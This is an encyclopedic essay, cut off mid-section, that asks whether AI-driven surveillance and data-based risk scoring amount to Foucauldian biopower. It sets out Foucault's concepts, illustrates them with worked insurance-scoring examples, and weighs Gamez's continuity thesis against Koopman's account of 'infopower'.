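# Does AI surveillance and data extraction amount to a new form of biopower?

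## What Foucault meant by biopower

Biopower is the term the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used for power that fosters, manages and regulates life, in individual bodies and whole populations. His examples came mostly from Europe between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and included schools and barracks that drilled bodies, states that counted births and deaths, and doctors who inoculated people against smallpox. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the term to systems that record what people do, where they go and how their bodies work, and use those records to make predictions. Some of these writers think the systems continue the power Foucault described, while others think the systems exercise a different kind of power, which his term fits badly.

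The question of whether AI surveillance and data extraction amount to a new form of biopower has three parts. Data extraction is the collection of records of people's behaviour, bodies or work by an organisation that then controls and uses them. The first part is whether the power is new, given that states have kept statistics on their inhabitants for centuries. The second is whether it is biopower or some other power that uses data about people. The third is whether it reaches life itself, meaning birth, illness, bodies and death, or only what people buy and watch. The answers can differ. A shop's recommendation system may use a new technique and have no bearing on anybody's health. A cancer register bears directly on health, though most of its methods would be familiar to a nineteenth-century statistician.

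All three answers depend on what Foucault meant, and he did not use his terms consistently. The philosopher Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson (2020), in *The Beginning of a Study of Biopower*, points out that he sometimes treats "biopower" and "biopolitics" as the same thing and at other times makes biopolitics one form of biopower, alongside discipline. In this second, tidier usage, biopolitics is the form that deals with populations.

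### Letting live and making live

Foucault set out the idea of biopower in 1976, in the last of that year's lectures at the Collège de France and in the closing chapter of the first volume of his *History of Sexuality*. Both start from sovereign power, the older power of a ruler to take goods, labour, time and, at the limit, life from his subjects. In *Right of Death and Power over Life*, Foucault writes that the right to kill depended on the defence of the sovereign and his own survival. A ruler could expose his subjects to death in war when enemies threatened him, and he could execute someone who rose against him and broke his laws. He exercised power over life only by killing and otherwise left people alone, so Foucault's formula for this power is to make die or let live.

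Foucault argues that from the seventeenth century a different kind of power developed around the sovereign's. It makes people's forces grow and organizes them, where the sovereign had taken or crushed them. It is a power to make live or let die, reversing the sovereign's right to take life or let live. An authority makes people live when it drains a marsh, pays for a hospital or insures workers against accidents. It lets them die when it does nothing or ends such measures.

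In *The Government of Living Beings*, the sociologist Thomas Lemke describes the conditions that Foucault thought made biopower possible. In the eighteenth century, farms and workshops produced more and medical knowledge of the body improved, so famine and epidemics became less pressing political problems. This allowed authorities to treat sickness, fertility and lifespan as things they could alter.

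Foucault thought the right to kill survived, but in the service of managing life. He held that modern racism justified it by marking out people whose deaths would supposedly make everyone else healthier. Law also survived, though it lost ground to the norm, a standard for judging a person or a population normal or abnormal. A law separates the permitted from the forbidden, but a norm has a scale, so power that works through norms measures people, compares them and ranks them. Vanessa Lemm and Miguel Vatter, in *Michel Foucault's perspective on biopolitics*, add that someone who breaks a law has made a choice, whereas someone who departs from a norm merely appears dysfunctional and has no position outside the norm from which to reject it.

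### The body and the population

In his 1976 account, Foucault describes two poles of biopower. One is discipline, which trains individual bodies to a norm through observation, examination and drill. It took shape in the seventeenth century in institutions such as armies, schools, workshops and hospitals. These institutions assign people to the tasks that suit them, fix the order of their movements, grade their training and monitor them constantly. They then separate those who can meet the norm from those who cannot. Foucault had argued in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that the same drill makes a body more useful and more obedient, each because of the other. Military drill, for example, trains a soldier both to fire faster and to follow orders. This link distinguishes discipline from harsh treatment alone, such as a slave owner's use of force to extract labour.

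The other pole, which formed in the second half of the eighteenth century, is the regulation of populations, or biopolitics proper. It deals with births, deaths, levels of illness and length of life, and with the surroundings that affect them. Foucault's examples in 1976 included policies on the birth rate, illnesses that are always present and sap a people's strength (as opposed to sudden plagues), old age and accidents, and the effects of climate and town life. The instruments are statistics, public hygiene and insurance. States organised much of this, but so did medical institutions, welfare funds and insurers. Nothing in Foucault's account makes the state the only possible holder of biopower, which matters for AI because private companies build and run a large share of the systems in question.

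Foucault uses "population" as a technical term for more than the number of people in a territory. His 1978 lectures, published in English as *Security, Territory, Population*, describe how eighteenth-century economists came to see population as something that varies with climate, taxes, marriage laws, dowry customs, the use of wet nurses and above all the food supply. A king cannot order it to grow, because his subjects might be unable to comply even if they wanted to, but he can influence it indirectly, for example by changing the flow of money or the rules on imports. Population also has regularities that no individual intends. In the seventeenth century, the London draper John Graunt found that consumption, fevers, gout and suicide each accounted for a steady proportion of the city's deaths. Every system that predicts behaviour from mass data relies on the fact that events that look like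 accidents or private decisions become predictable when enough of them are counted.

The two poles overlap. Foucault gave sexuality so much attention because it belongs to both. Parents, doctors and teachers can watch and correct people's sexual behavior, which also affects how many children a population has. Lemke treats the individual and the mass as two sides of one political technology. He cites the eighteenth-century police, who both disciplined people and helped the state regulate the population.

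### How smallpox produces a norm

On 11 January 1978, Foucault began his new course by distinguishing a mechanism he called security from law and discipline, using theft as an example. A legal code forbids theft and fixes a penalty. Discipline adds surveillance beforehand and corrective work in prison afterwards. Under security, officials also ask what the average rate of theft is in a town or social class, what theft and its repression cost, and when it is better to put up with a little more theft. They then settle on an average they regard as optimal and a range around it that they will tolerate.

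He then applied the same contrast to disease. Medieval authorities excluded lepers by law and religious ritual. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, authorities in plague towns regulated when people could go out and what they could eat, and sent inspectors into their homes. With smallpox in the eighteenth century, the main task was to find out how many people caught it, at what age, and how their chance of dying compared with the risk of dying from inoculation.

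On 25 January Foucault returned to smallpox and gave figures. Every newborn had a 2 in 3 chance of catching the disease, and the mortality rate for the whole population was 1 in 7.782, or nearly 1 in 8. He said "morbidity", the rate of illness, but his editors changed the word to "mortality". The change makes sense because he goes on to call the rate a very high mortality, and because an illness rate of 1 in 8 would be hard to reconcile with a 2 in 3 chance of infection. If both figures describe the same people over a lifetime, about 13 per cent of them died of smallpox, or roughly one in five of those who caught it.

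Inoculation, available in Europe from about 1720, gave people a small, controlled case of smallpox to prevent a severe one. Vaccination gradually replaced it from 1800. Medical theory could explain neither, and Foucault thinks they gained acceptance partly because people could describe them in terms of probability. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculation would save several thousand people for society even though it killed some infants. He concluded that princes would always have an interest in favouring it, provided one set aside the individual's point of view. His fellow mathematician d'Alembert attacked Bernoulli's essay the same year.

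Counting changed how doctors understood disease. They had spoken of a "prevailing disease" that belonged to a place or a way of life, but now they saw *cases* spread over a population. From the cases, an official could work out the *risk* for each age, town and occupation. Because risks differed, some conditions counted as *dangers*, such as being under three or living in a town rather than the country. Foucault uses *crisis* for the moment when cases lead to more cases until something checks them.

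The norm comes out of this material in four steps.

1. Officials take everyone together, sick and well, and compute the overall rate. This is the "normal" mortality, in the plain sense of what one should expect.
2. They compute the same rate for each age group, district and occupation, which gives many curves, each of them normal for its own group.
3. They compare the curves and find the groups that do worst, such as small children.
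4. They act to pull those groups towards the general curve.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the target moves. Suppose children under three make up a quarter of a town and die at a rate of 20 in 100, while everyone else dies at 5 in 100. The overall rate is 8.75. A campaign then cuts the children's rate to 10, close to the old average. But this also lowers the average to 6.25, so the children's rate is still well above it. Foucault notes this effect in passing. A norm of this kind has no fixed end point, because each success shifts the standard.

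In discipline, the norm comes first. A drill manual sets the correct posture before any recruit has picked up a musket, and recruits then count as normal or abnormal by comparison with it. Foucault called this "normation" and kept "normalisation" for the smallpox procedure, where the norm is derived from the distribution.

The distinction is useful, but it can make the statistical norm look more neutral than it is. A table of death rates does not contain the judgement that fewer deaths are better. People bring that judgement to it, and Foucault half concedes the point when he calls some distributions "more favorable" than others. Hardly anyone would object to the judgement in the case of smallpox, but with theft, hours worked or money spent, deciding which curve is favourable is a political choice, even when the curve itself is accurate. Lemm and Vatter trace the biopolitical norm to biology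 instead. For them it derives from the capacity of living organisms to regulate themselves and set new norms when old ones would keep them ill, an idea Foucault took from the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem. The smallpox lecture itself relies much more on statistics.

Foucault had made famous the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen inspector can watch every inmate. In the same 1978 lecture, he called it modern in one sense and archaic in another, since a ruler who sees everything each subject does is "the oldest dream of the oldest sovereign". Security requires only enough knowledge of the population to act at the right level, without watching everyone all the time. So we cannot tell from the amount of surveillance alone whether a system exercises biopower in the 1978 sense.

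### From biopower to governmentality

Foucault first spoke of biopolitics in a 1974 lecture on social medicine in Rio de Janeiro. By 1976 he had described the two poles of biopower. After a sabbatical year, he opened his 1978 course by announcing that he would study what he had called, "somewhat vaguely, bio-power", meaning the ways in which political strategy, from the eighteenth century on, began to take account of the fact that human beings are a biological species. Three weeks later he said that a better title for the course would have been a history of "governmentality".

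During the January lectures, Foucault noticed that the more he talked about population, the less he said "sovereign" and the more he said "government". He was reading the French physiocrats, mid-eighteenth-century economists who thought officials should work with the rise and fall of supply instead of trying to prevent food shortages by decree. They took the same view of people's desires. François Quesnay, their leading figure, held that nobody can stop people from living where they expect to profit most. The problem shifted from when a sovereign could rightfully refuse his subjects' desires to how to allow them, within limits, so that private interests add up to a general one. Foucault saw in this the beginnings of liberal government, which needs people to move, trade and choose, and manages the dangers that result.

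Governmentality is Foucault's term for the ways of thinking and the techniques by which the state and others guide people's conduct. Lemm and Vatter gloss it as the "conduct of conduct", meaning that a person governed by others also governs himself. They trace it to what Foucault called pastoral power, the Christian model of a shepherd responsible for the whole flock and for each sheep, who learns each believer's inner truth through confession. Foucault's 1982 essay "The Subject and Power" defines government very broadly, as shaping the field in which other people can act. This includes directing children, souls, communities and the sick as well as running states. The definition no longer refers to biology, so an app that nudges its users to save money governs them in this sense, though it would be a stretch to call it biopower.

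Scholars disagree about how far Foucault left biopower behind. Rachel Adams, in Critical Legal Thinking's *Michel Foucault* (2017), recounts that in the 1979 course, *The Birth of Biopolitics*, he said he had thought of lecturing on biopolitics that year but first had to deal with the history of liberal reason. He then gave the concept no further direct attention, although the course was named after it. Notes on the lectures in Columbia Law School's *7/13* describe some continuity between 1976 and 1978 in the ideas of security and population, but also a distinct break. Erlenbusch-Anderson argues for continuity. She reads the 1978 course as tracing the practices that gave rise to the population pole of biopower, as Foucault's earlier work on prisons and asylums had done for the disciplinary pole. The smallpox lecture supports her, since it is the most detailed account of population-level power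 in any of these texts and belongs to a course that Foucault introduced as a study of biopower.

Foucault left the concept of biopower unfinished. The volume of the *History of Sexuality* that was to develop it never appeared. Late in his life, an interviewer asked whether he should be writing a genealogy of biopower. Foucault answered that he had no time for it then but had to do it. He died in 1984. Lemke finds three different meanings of "biopolitics" in his work: a break in the history of sovereign power, the mechanism behind modern racism, and an art of government that arrives with liberalism. Anyone who says that AI is or is not biopower "in Foucault's sense" is therefore relying on some of his texts over others.

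### A demanding definition

In *Biopower Today* (2006), the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and the sociologist Nikolas Rose tried to make these sketches usable for research. They proposed that biopower must include at least three elements.

- **Truth claims about life.** There must be one or more bodies of supposed truth about the vital character of human beings, and authorities whom others accept as competent to speak it. The claims need not be strictly biological. They can mix biology with demography or sociology, as genetics does when it speaks of a person's "susceptibility" to a disease.
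- **Interventions in the name of life and health.** There must be strategies for acting on people collectively. The group can be a nation, but it can also be a category of race, gender or religion, or a new community that forms around a shared diagnosis.
- **Subjectification.** People must come to understand themselves in the terms of those truths and work on themselves accordingly, for the sake of their own health, their family's or that of the population.

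An antenatal screening programme easily meets the requirements for biopower. Geneticists make claims about risk, a health service offers tests to a whole group, and prospective parents begin to think of themselves as carriers and make decisions on that basis. A score that ranks customers by how likely they are to cancel a subscription does not qualify, because it involves no claim about life or health. Hospital software that flags patients who may deteriorate, without the patients ever learning of it, is a harder case. It meets the requirements on truth and intervention, but not obviously the one on subjectification, because patients cannot work on themselves in response to a warning they never see.

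Rabinow and Rose wanted a strict test for what counts as biopower. They were arguing against the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who holds that all power over life ultimately rests on the power to kill and takes the concentration camp as its model, and against Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who extend biopower to the whole of global capitalism. Rabinow and Rose agree that the National Socialist state combined biopower with an unlimited right to kill, but point out that Foucault treated that combination as exceptional. Seeing the camp in every public health measure trivialises the camp and leaves critics unable to tell one measure from another.

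Achille Mbembe, the Cameroonian theorist, thinks Foucault's concept explains too little about domination by violence. His own account, which he calls necropolitics, centres on the decision about who may live and who must die. Lemm and Vatter use Foucault's vocabulary more loosely, and give biometrics and "all sorts of profiling" as typical present-day technologies of security. On their usage, much AI surveillance counts as biopolitical almost by definition.

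Of Rabinow and Rose's requirements, subjectification has the least support in Foucault's own texts. Adams reports the common complaint that his writing on biopower seems to disregard the subject. She answers that biopower has to be read together with discipline and the other forms of power, which act more directly on people's sense of themselves. If she is right, Rabinow and Rose have built into the definition of biopower something that Foucault spread over several concepts. A system that manages a population's health without changing anybody's self-understanding would then fail their test but still be a fair example of what he described in the smallpox lecture. Their definition is best treated as a strict standard. Meeting it makes a system biopower on nearly every account except Agamben's, though some systems that fail it may still qualify under a looser definition.

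### From data to action

These systems vary widely, but most follow the same four steps. For example, a health insurer might want to know which of its members will end up in hospital.

The process begins with *data*. The insurer holds claims for treatment, prescriptions, ages and addresses, and perhaps step counts from wristbands that members agreed to wear. It collected most of this for another purpose, usually billing. Its staff link each person's records. AI can already help at this stage, for instance by turning recorded phone calls into text or scanned letters into database entries. In a system that uses cameras, software matches a face to a name at this stage.

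The insurer builds a *profile* from the data, which is a set of data and inferences about a person or group that it can use to predict or decide something. Software reduces the records to a list of variables, such as the number of prescriptions in the past year or the distance to the nearest clinic. Some entries are guesses. For example, a member who has never mentioned smoking may be labeled a "probable smoker" because of a pattern in the other records.

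A *risk score* is a model's estimate, based on a person's profile, of how likely an outcome is. To make the model, engineers take the profiles of, say, 200,000 past members and note which of them went into hospital within a year. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions closely fit those outcomes, and the engineers then test the model on members whose records they had held back. For a new member, the model might return 0.12. If it is well calibrated, about 12 in 100 people with that score will go into hospital within the year, but nobody can tell from the score whether this member will be one of them. The smallpox tables worked the same way with a handful of variables, mainly age, place and occupation. A current model may use thousands, and can sort people into groups so small that the score looks like a fact about one person.

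The next step is *action*, which requires the insurer to set a threshold. Suppose a nurse's visit costs £100, a hospital stay costs £4,000, and visits prevent a quarter of the admissions that would otherwise occur. For a member with score *p*, a visit saves on average *p* × 0.25 × £4,000, or £1,000 × *p*. This is more than the visit costs when *p* is above 0.10, so the member at 0.12 gets a nurse and a neighbour at 0.09 does not. Some organisations have a person review the list first, while others let the software book the visits.

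The score does not determine how the insurer uses it. Given the same score of 0.12, the insurer could send a nurse, raise the premium where the law allows it, or quietly stop advertising in the member's district. Whatever it does will also change the records used to train the next model. If nurse visits work, fewer of these members will go into hospital, and a model trained on the new records will score similar people as low risk unless the engineers account for the visits.

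## The case that AI data collection continues biopower

The simplest view of AI surveillance is that it is the power Foucault described, with better instruments. The philosopher Patrick Gamez defends this view most fully in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self* (2023). He argues that mass data collection, and the machine learning that relies on it, grew out of liberal biopolitics and still belong to it. His opponents take biopolitics to be power over whole populations of organisms, which would exclude a system that scores individuals by what they click on. Gamez replies that Foucault's biopolitics always dealt with individuals too, and that it had moved beyond biology by the end of Foucault's own account.

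### Each sheep and the whole flock

Gamez bases the claim about individuals on Foucault's 1979 Tanner lectures, given six months after his course on the birth of biopolitics. Foucault traced modern political reason back to pastoral power and the early modern police, and said its inevitable effects were "both individualization and totalization". If so, a form of power with these origins does not become a different kind of power once it is used to score individuals.

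Foucault does not use the word "biopolitics" in those lectures. Gamez suggests that he avoided it because an American audience would hardly have known the technical term, since the book that introduced it had come out in English only the year before. That is plausible, but it is an inference. Foucault's 1976 account supports Gamez more firmly because it already treats discipline as one pole of biopower. The objection that biopower ignores individuals therefore applies only to the narrower term, "biopolitics".

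Gamez next turns to liberalism, which Foucault thought one had to understand to grasp biopolitics. On Gamez's reading, the police state and the liberal state both aimed at the population's wellbeing. The police pursued it through constant supervision, while liberal governments manage the conditions in which people make their own choices, which includes providing for those who lose money, get hurt or fall ill. The German ordoliberals, market economists whose ideas shaped post-war West Germany, expected growth to let everyone buy private insurance, while France spread the risks across society. Both policies require someone to work out how large the risks are and who faces them, and Gamez traces today's demand for data to that task.

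### How people acquired numbers

Someone had to collect the figures before anyone could calculate such risks. In his early-1980s essay *Biopower and the Avalanche of Printed Numbers*, the philosopher Ian Hacking places the decisive change between 1820 and 1840, when the printing of numbers grew exponentially while the printing of words grew only linearly.

His best example is sickness. British workers had formed friendly societies, small clubs that paid members who fell ill, but nobody knew what to charge because there were no figures on how often people fell ill at each age. In 1825 a committee of the House of Commons questioned John Finlaison, chief actuary of the National Debt Office. He testified that death followed a law of nature but sickness did not. The Highland Society of Scotland had just published rates showing that sickness did. Finlaison compared them with the figures for the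 British army at home and found that soldiers were ill more than three times as often as the Scottish workers. Because soldiers were young and had passed a health check, he concluded that the Scottish figures must be wrong, when in fact the barracks were making the soldiers ill.

By 1837 William Farr, who went on to run the national register of births and deaths for forty years, was publishing the laws of sickness that Finlaison had thought impossible. Some of his material had been lying in offices for years. The East India Company had listed 2,461 London labourers and recorded each man's sick days for ten years. The company had gathered the data for its own purposes, and the entries described individuals, though Farr wanted only the rates. The records that insurers now feed to their models also describe individuals and were also gathered by organisations for their own purposes.

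Hacking's account fits this case less easily on the question of what the counting achieved. New France took a census of its 3,215 colonists in 1666 and followed it with tax breaks for large families, which did not have the desired effect. He thinks this is the usual outcome: "the intended, overt biopolitics never worked". The lasting effect came from the categories clerks used. Officials devised occupational classes and standard lists of causes of death, and everyone has since had to fit into one of them. The United States census had 4 questions in 1790, 156 in 1870 and 13,010 in 1880, and the 1890 count introduced punched cards, a technology that led in part to IBM. If Hacking is right, biopower has always been better at sorting people than at changing their lives, so a scoring system could work quite badly and still be a form of biopower.

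Life insurers applied population statistics to individuals. Dan Bouk's history of the American industry, *How Our Days Became Numbered* (2015), describes a long contest between "classing" and "smoothing". Classing means sorting applicants into finer and finer groups, ideally assessing each person separately, while smoothing means merging people into larger groups until their differences average out and a regular pattern appears. Companies needed some of each and fought over the mixture. Legislators argued about whether insurers could discriminate by race, and inside the companies doctors quarrelled with actuaries.

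In the history Gamez draws on, insurers who had set out to predict deaths came to put a money value on lives, then tried to postpone the deaths through medical intervention and public health measures. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, in its summary of Bouk's project, dates the turning point to 1905, when investigations in New York disgraced senior executives and left them open to new uses for their data. In the 1930s the federal government calculated Social Security contributions using methods the life insurers had already established. This history is the strongest evidence for continuity because the same records were used to price people, profit from them and keep them alive longer.

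In *Seeing like a market*, the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy (2017) report that New York Life adopted the first numerical insurance rating in the United States in about 1903, giving a value to each factor that affected a person's insurability. They argue that modern organisations follow a "data imperative" to collect as much as they can before they know how to use it. Organisations do this because professional advisers recommend it, other firms do it, and the technology makes it possible. A company keeps its recorded calls and online chats because it assumes somebody will eventually find a use for them.

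Gamez sees this imperative as serving a deeper drive to score and rank people by risk. Fourcade and Healy say that firms sort people for profit once they have the data, but in their account much of the collection is ceremonial and the use comes later. This difference doesn't defeat Gamez's argument, because a form of power can exist without anyone planning it. But it does mean that we can't tell what a given set of data is for from the history of collection.

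### From one rate to a personal score

A hypothetical insurer illustrates what changes as classification becomes finer. It has 10,000 members, of whom 800 go into hospital each year at £4,000 a stay. Its total bill, ignoring overheads and profit, is £3.2 million.

Suppose first that the insurer charges everyone £320. The norm is 8 admissions per 100 members, and the insurer acts on the members as a group. It can raise the premium or send everybody the same leaflet without knowing anything about individual members. Barry and Charpentier (2020) note in *Personalization as a promise* that statistics and insurance shared this aggregate view, which reveals regularities that nobody could see in a single life.

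The insurer then divides its members by age. Insurers usually segment on simple data like this because better predictors are hard to obtain (Steiner, 2018). The 6,000 members under 50 have 240 admissions a year, or 4 per 100, and the 4,000 older members have 560, or 14 per 100. Premiums become £160 and £560. Each class now has its own norm. Like the smallpox officials, the insurer can compare both norms with the general rate of 8 per 100 and try to lower the worse one. It might send a nurse to everybody aged 50 or over. Because it acts on the class, a fit sixty-year-old gets the same treatment and price as a typical one.

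Finally the insurer builds a model from prescriptions, past claims and step counts. Ann and Ben are both 60, but the model scores Ann at 0.05 and Ben at 0.30, so she pays £200 and he pays £1,200. If Ben takes up walking and his score falls to 0.24, he saves £240. His score last year is now a norm for him, alongside the norms for his class and the whole membership. The insurer acts on Ben himself through an incentive he is free to ignore, which is close to what Gamez means by liberal government.

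Gamez suspects that this last step may bring biopolitics to an end, or at least to its closure. He sees grouping people as a leftover from the days when insurers could do no better. On this point the case for continuity is stronger than he allows. Ben's 0.30 is a rate among people who score as he does, so without them he would have no score. If the model became perfect, every score would be 0 or 1, each member would pay either nothing or the full £4,000, and there would be no insurance left to sell. Steiner argues more generally that insurers necessarily mix pooling with selection. Insurers have also moved more slowly than forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance*, Charpentier and Vamparys (2025) find a significant gap between the behaviour-based policies that were promised and those that insurers offer, and identify eight obstacles.

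LPE Project's *Learning Like a State* extends the data imperative to governments and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a state that governs by data deals with "dividuals" rather than populations or rational economic individuals. "Dividuals" is the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's word for slices of people and things, such as a hospital visit, a police stop or a commute. But eighteenth-century doctors had already separated the case of smallpox from the person who caught it, and Foucault treated that step as part of the new power over populations. The insurer in the example makes a similar separation when it predicts admissions and has no other interest in Ben.

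### Categories that keep moving

The members' ages in the insurance example are fixed, but John Cheney-Lippold's *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011) examines online marketing, where even the categories are guesses. Analytics companies infer a visitor's gender from the sites she visits. They then adjust what "male" and "female" mean as the behaviour of people in each category shifts, so "male" comes to mean whatever people already classed as male tend to do. The philosopher Robin James, writing on The Society Pages, gives the example of the cartoon *My Little Pony*, which might count towards "female" when a young girl watches it and towards "male" when one of its adult male fans does.

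Cheney-Lippold calls this "soft biopolitics" and offers it as a supplement to Foucault. As in the smallpox procedure, the norm comes from the distribution and moves with it, and a marketing firm has no more reason than the eighteenth-century officials did to make everyone match a fixed ideal. James explains that Facebook gains more by finding advertisements that suit her own way of being a woman than by pushing her toward one feminine ideal, since she will buy combat boots but not nappies.

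The methods are similar, but the smallpox officials adjusted their norm to reduce deaths, whereas the marketing firm adjusts its categories to get more clicks. This model also separates gender from the body, so the prefix "bio" is odd here. The term "biopower" fits much better where an inferred category decides who lives. Gandy (2018), reviewing Cheney-Lippold's later book, notes that its first chapter opens with drones targeting people whom a data-based assessment has labelled terrorists.

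Several papers from 2025 apply Foucault's vocabulary to current AI, but not all of them argue for the connection. Kubilay (2025), in *The political construction of artificial intelligence*, calls AI a contemporary technique of biopolitical power and says that it now acts on data about fertility, health and causes of death. He explains Foucault's concepts at length but mostly asserts that AI fits them. His example is recruitment software that favours certain values while appearing rational, which has little to do with health.

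Storace (2025), in *Biopotere e biopolitica*, argues that Western politics has continuously taken charge of life since at least Hobbes. He largely asserts rather than argues that algorithmic government repeats the same rationality, and he adds that it acts on flows of data representing the body and no longer on the body itself. That addition concedes more than his case for continuity requires. When a nurse visits Ben because of a score, his data is used to act on his body, just as mortality tables were used to act on the infants whom doctors inoculated.

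Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, argues that large language models such as ChatGPT steer what users do and what they accept as true or relevant through their interfaces and predictions. This is a reasonable argument about governmentality. Lagdameo's further claim that these systems regulate populations would need evidence that some rate, such as illness or births, changes because people consult chatbots.

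### Whether the power is still about life

Most commercial data concerns shopping, searching and viewing. To bring it under biopolitics, Gamez has to widen the idea of wellbeing. He says that under liberalism wellbeing comes to mean something like the "satisfaction of subjective preferences", a phrase that is his own and not Foucault's. The market then reveals what people want, and algorithms that read behaviour take over the market's job. (He also thinks that this alters how people know themselves, which is a separate claim.)

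Widening the concept this way removes most of its content. A streaming service satisfies preferences, but so does a greengrocer. If both exercise biopower, the word no longer distinguishes a cancer register from a shop, and Rabinow and Rose's complaint about theorists who find biopower in all of global capitalism also applies to Gamez.

His best answer is that risk connects the biological to the economic. He cites Foucault's 1979 remark that genetics might make it possible to recognise individuals at risk, and the type of risk they run, throughout their lives. Bouk's insurers made the same connection when they priced lives and then prolonged them. Their profit motive does not rule them out as an example of biopower, since Bernoulli also recommended inoculation to princes as being in their interest. The answer covers life and health insurance, pensions and sick pay, but it is hard to see how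 it covers advertising for goods such as boots.

Satisfying people's preferences can also leave them worse off. Fourcade and Healy point out that companies may pay high prices for lists of people with gambling problems, or with chronic diseases that require medication, because a customer who scores badly can be very profitable. A gambler on such a list receives the offers he finds hardest to refuse. The firm treats his behaviour as a preference and satisfies it, but nobody in the transaction is looking after his life. Fourcade and Healy conclude that markets see differently from states and call for a different analysis, so their work does not fit easily into a continuous history of biopower.

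Even in health insurance, the two aims can diverge. In the earlier example, the insurer has 10,000 members, and nurse's visits cost £100 each and prevent a quarter of admissions. If the insurer visits all 4,000 members aged 50 or over, it spends £400,000 and prevents 140 admissions that would have cost £560,000, a net saving of £160,000. With individual scores, it can visit only the members who score above the break-even point of 0.10. If there are 2,500 of them, of all ages, with 500 expected admissions between them, the insurer spends £250,000, prevents 125 admissions and saves £250,000 net. Using the scores saves it another £90,000, but 15 more admissions take place.

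A public health service with the same £400,000 budget could use the same scores to choose the 4,000 people at highest risk, and would prevent at least 140 admissions, probably more. Both organisations manage illness across a population, so both exercise biopower in Foucault's broad sense. But only the health service uses the scores to prevent as much illness as its budget allows, and we can't capture that difference if we equate wellbeing with satisfied preferences.

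## The case that data formats are a separate form of power

In the argument for continuity, records are material for measuring risk, so the main question is how an insurer or a health service uses them. The American philosopher Colin Koopman thinks this analysis starts too late. In his view, people come under a kind of power as soon as somebody designs a form and fills it in with information about them. He calls this infopower, and in *How We Became Our Data* (2019) he argues that it is distinct from sovereign power, discipline and biopower.

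### Formats and fastening

As Koopman explains in *The Political Theory of Data* (2021), a format is the specification that structures data, such as a blank form, database field or drop-down menu, so that people and machines can record, store, process and retrieve it. His example is the gender menu on a website's registration page, where a user cannot enter a gender that is not listed. He connects this to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948 and measured information by the amount of choice available. If a menu has *n* equally likely options, one answer carries log₂ *n* bits, so two options give 1 bit, three about 1.6 and thirty about 4.9. Before any user answers, whoever writes the menu has therefore already limited what the database can hold.

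Koopman (2018), in *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics*, uses the word "fastening" to mean both that formats tie a person to a data point and that they speed up how others can handle that person. An email address ties its owner to a network of people who expect replies, and makes replying much quicker. On social media, users pick their interests from lists the company has prepared and can befriend only people who also have profiles. In return, they can find friends and exchange messages in seconds. The speed depends on the tie. For example, a bank can approve a payment instantly only if an account number already links the customer to a file. Paur (2024), in *Infopower and the Ideology of Extraction*, compares fastening to the safety bar on a roller coaster, which has to lock riders in place before the machine can throw them about.

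Most writing on the politics of data focuses on algorithms. Koopman objects that an algorithm can only process data that already has a structure, and he cites the title of a 1976 textbook by the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. He also thinks formats can burden people without any algorithm. For example, official databases are built to hold one fixed legal name per person. He suggests adding up the hours women spend changing their names at dozens of offices after a marriage or divorce, and subtracting the hours men spend, a difference that can exist without anyone intending it.

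### How infopower differs from the other three

Koopman compares forms of power by what they do, whom they act on and which techniques they use. He reserves "biopower" for power over populations and treats discipline separately. He describes the aims of discipline and biopower, but not, in the same terms, those of sovereign power and infopower. The table below therefore takes the aim of sovereign power from Foucault's account of the ruler who kills to defend himself, and the aim of infopower from Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson's contribution to a symposium on Koopman's book in Syndicate, an online forum. She describes information as both the foundation and the goal of the way of thinking that Koopman calls the "data episteme".

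| Form of power | Operation | Target | Techniques | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign power | Forbidding and permitting | Legal citizens and enslaved people | Violence, law, command | The ruler's own defence and survival |
| Discipline | Normalising | Individual bodies | Surveillance, examination, drill | An obedient, useful body |
| Biopower | Regulating | Living populations | Demography, statistics, security | A healthy, productive population |
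| Infopower | Fastening | Informational persons | Formats and forms | Information itself |

Biopower and infopower differ most clearly in their targets. Officials who regulate a birth rate need to know how many children are born in each district, but not who they are. A birth certificate attaches a name, a sex, a place and a date to one child, and other people deal with that person through these entries from then on. McWhorter, reviewing *How We Became Our Data*, writes that infopower is about accounting, not life. It tends to leave people who lack the right documents invisible rather than punish them, and that invisibility brings hardship.

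Koopman accepts that one form can serve several kinds of power. The United States Census Bureau wanted birth certificates partly for vital statistics, which is a biopolitical purpose. But he argues that this purpose does not fully explain them. Statistics alone would have required only anonymous tallies, not a standard name for everybody and a means of proving it.

Jennifer Forestal, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, thinks the line between infopower and sovereign power is too neat. In August 2020 the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before returning to campus, but the website for ordering tests omitted some states, including Rhode Island and New Jersey. Students from those states could not comply, which looks very much like a prohibition. Koopman answers that sovereign power ultimately rests on physical force. His example is redlining,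 the practice of denying mortgages in black and mixed neighbourhoods, which professionals with clipboards carried out with little violence. The Virginia case fits his view that forms of power overlap, because the university's rule kept untested students out and the website's incomplete list of states determined which students could satisfy it.

### Three American histories

Koopman supports his argument with three histories from the United States, one for each stage of data processing. The history of birth registration (1913–1937) covers input, that of personality testing (1917–1937) covers processing, and that of racial data in real estate (1923–1937) covers output. The dates come from the contents list published by Foucault News (2019).

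In 1903 the Census Bureau began a campaign to standardise birth registration, and it soon set a goal of registering at least 90 per cent of births in every state, which the states did not reach until 1933. *Birth Certificate Standardization*, from the Our Data Ourselves research project at the University of Oregon, attributes the delay to the lack of a reliable way to test how complete the registers were. Nobody could calculate the percentage without a separate count of births. From 1913 the Children's Bureau, a federal agency, worked on a test in which canvassers recorded births on standard cards.

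The Bureau opened its 1919 pamphlet on the test with the question "Who are you?" and observed that anyone could answer, but that some people would find it hard to prove their answer. Jeremy Bentham had proposed to settle the same question by tattooing everyone's name on their wrist. The certificate settled it on paper, and each field acquired its own uses. The date of birth showed whether a child was old enough to work, the place of birth mattered for immigration, and race mattered in states that banned interracial marriage.

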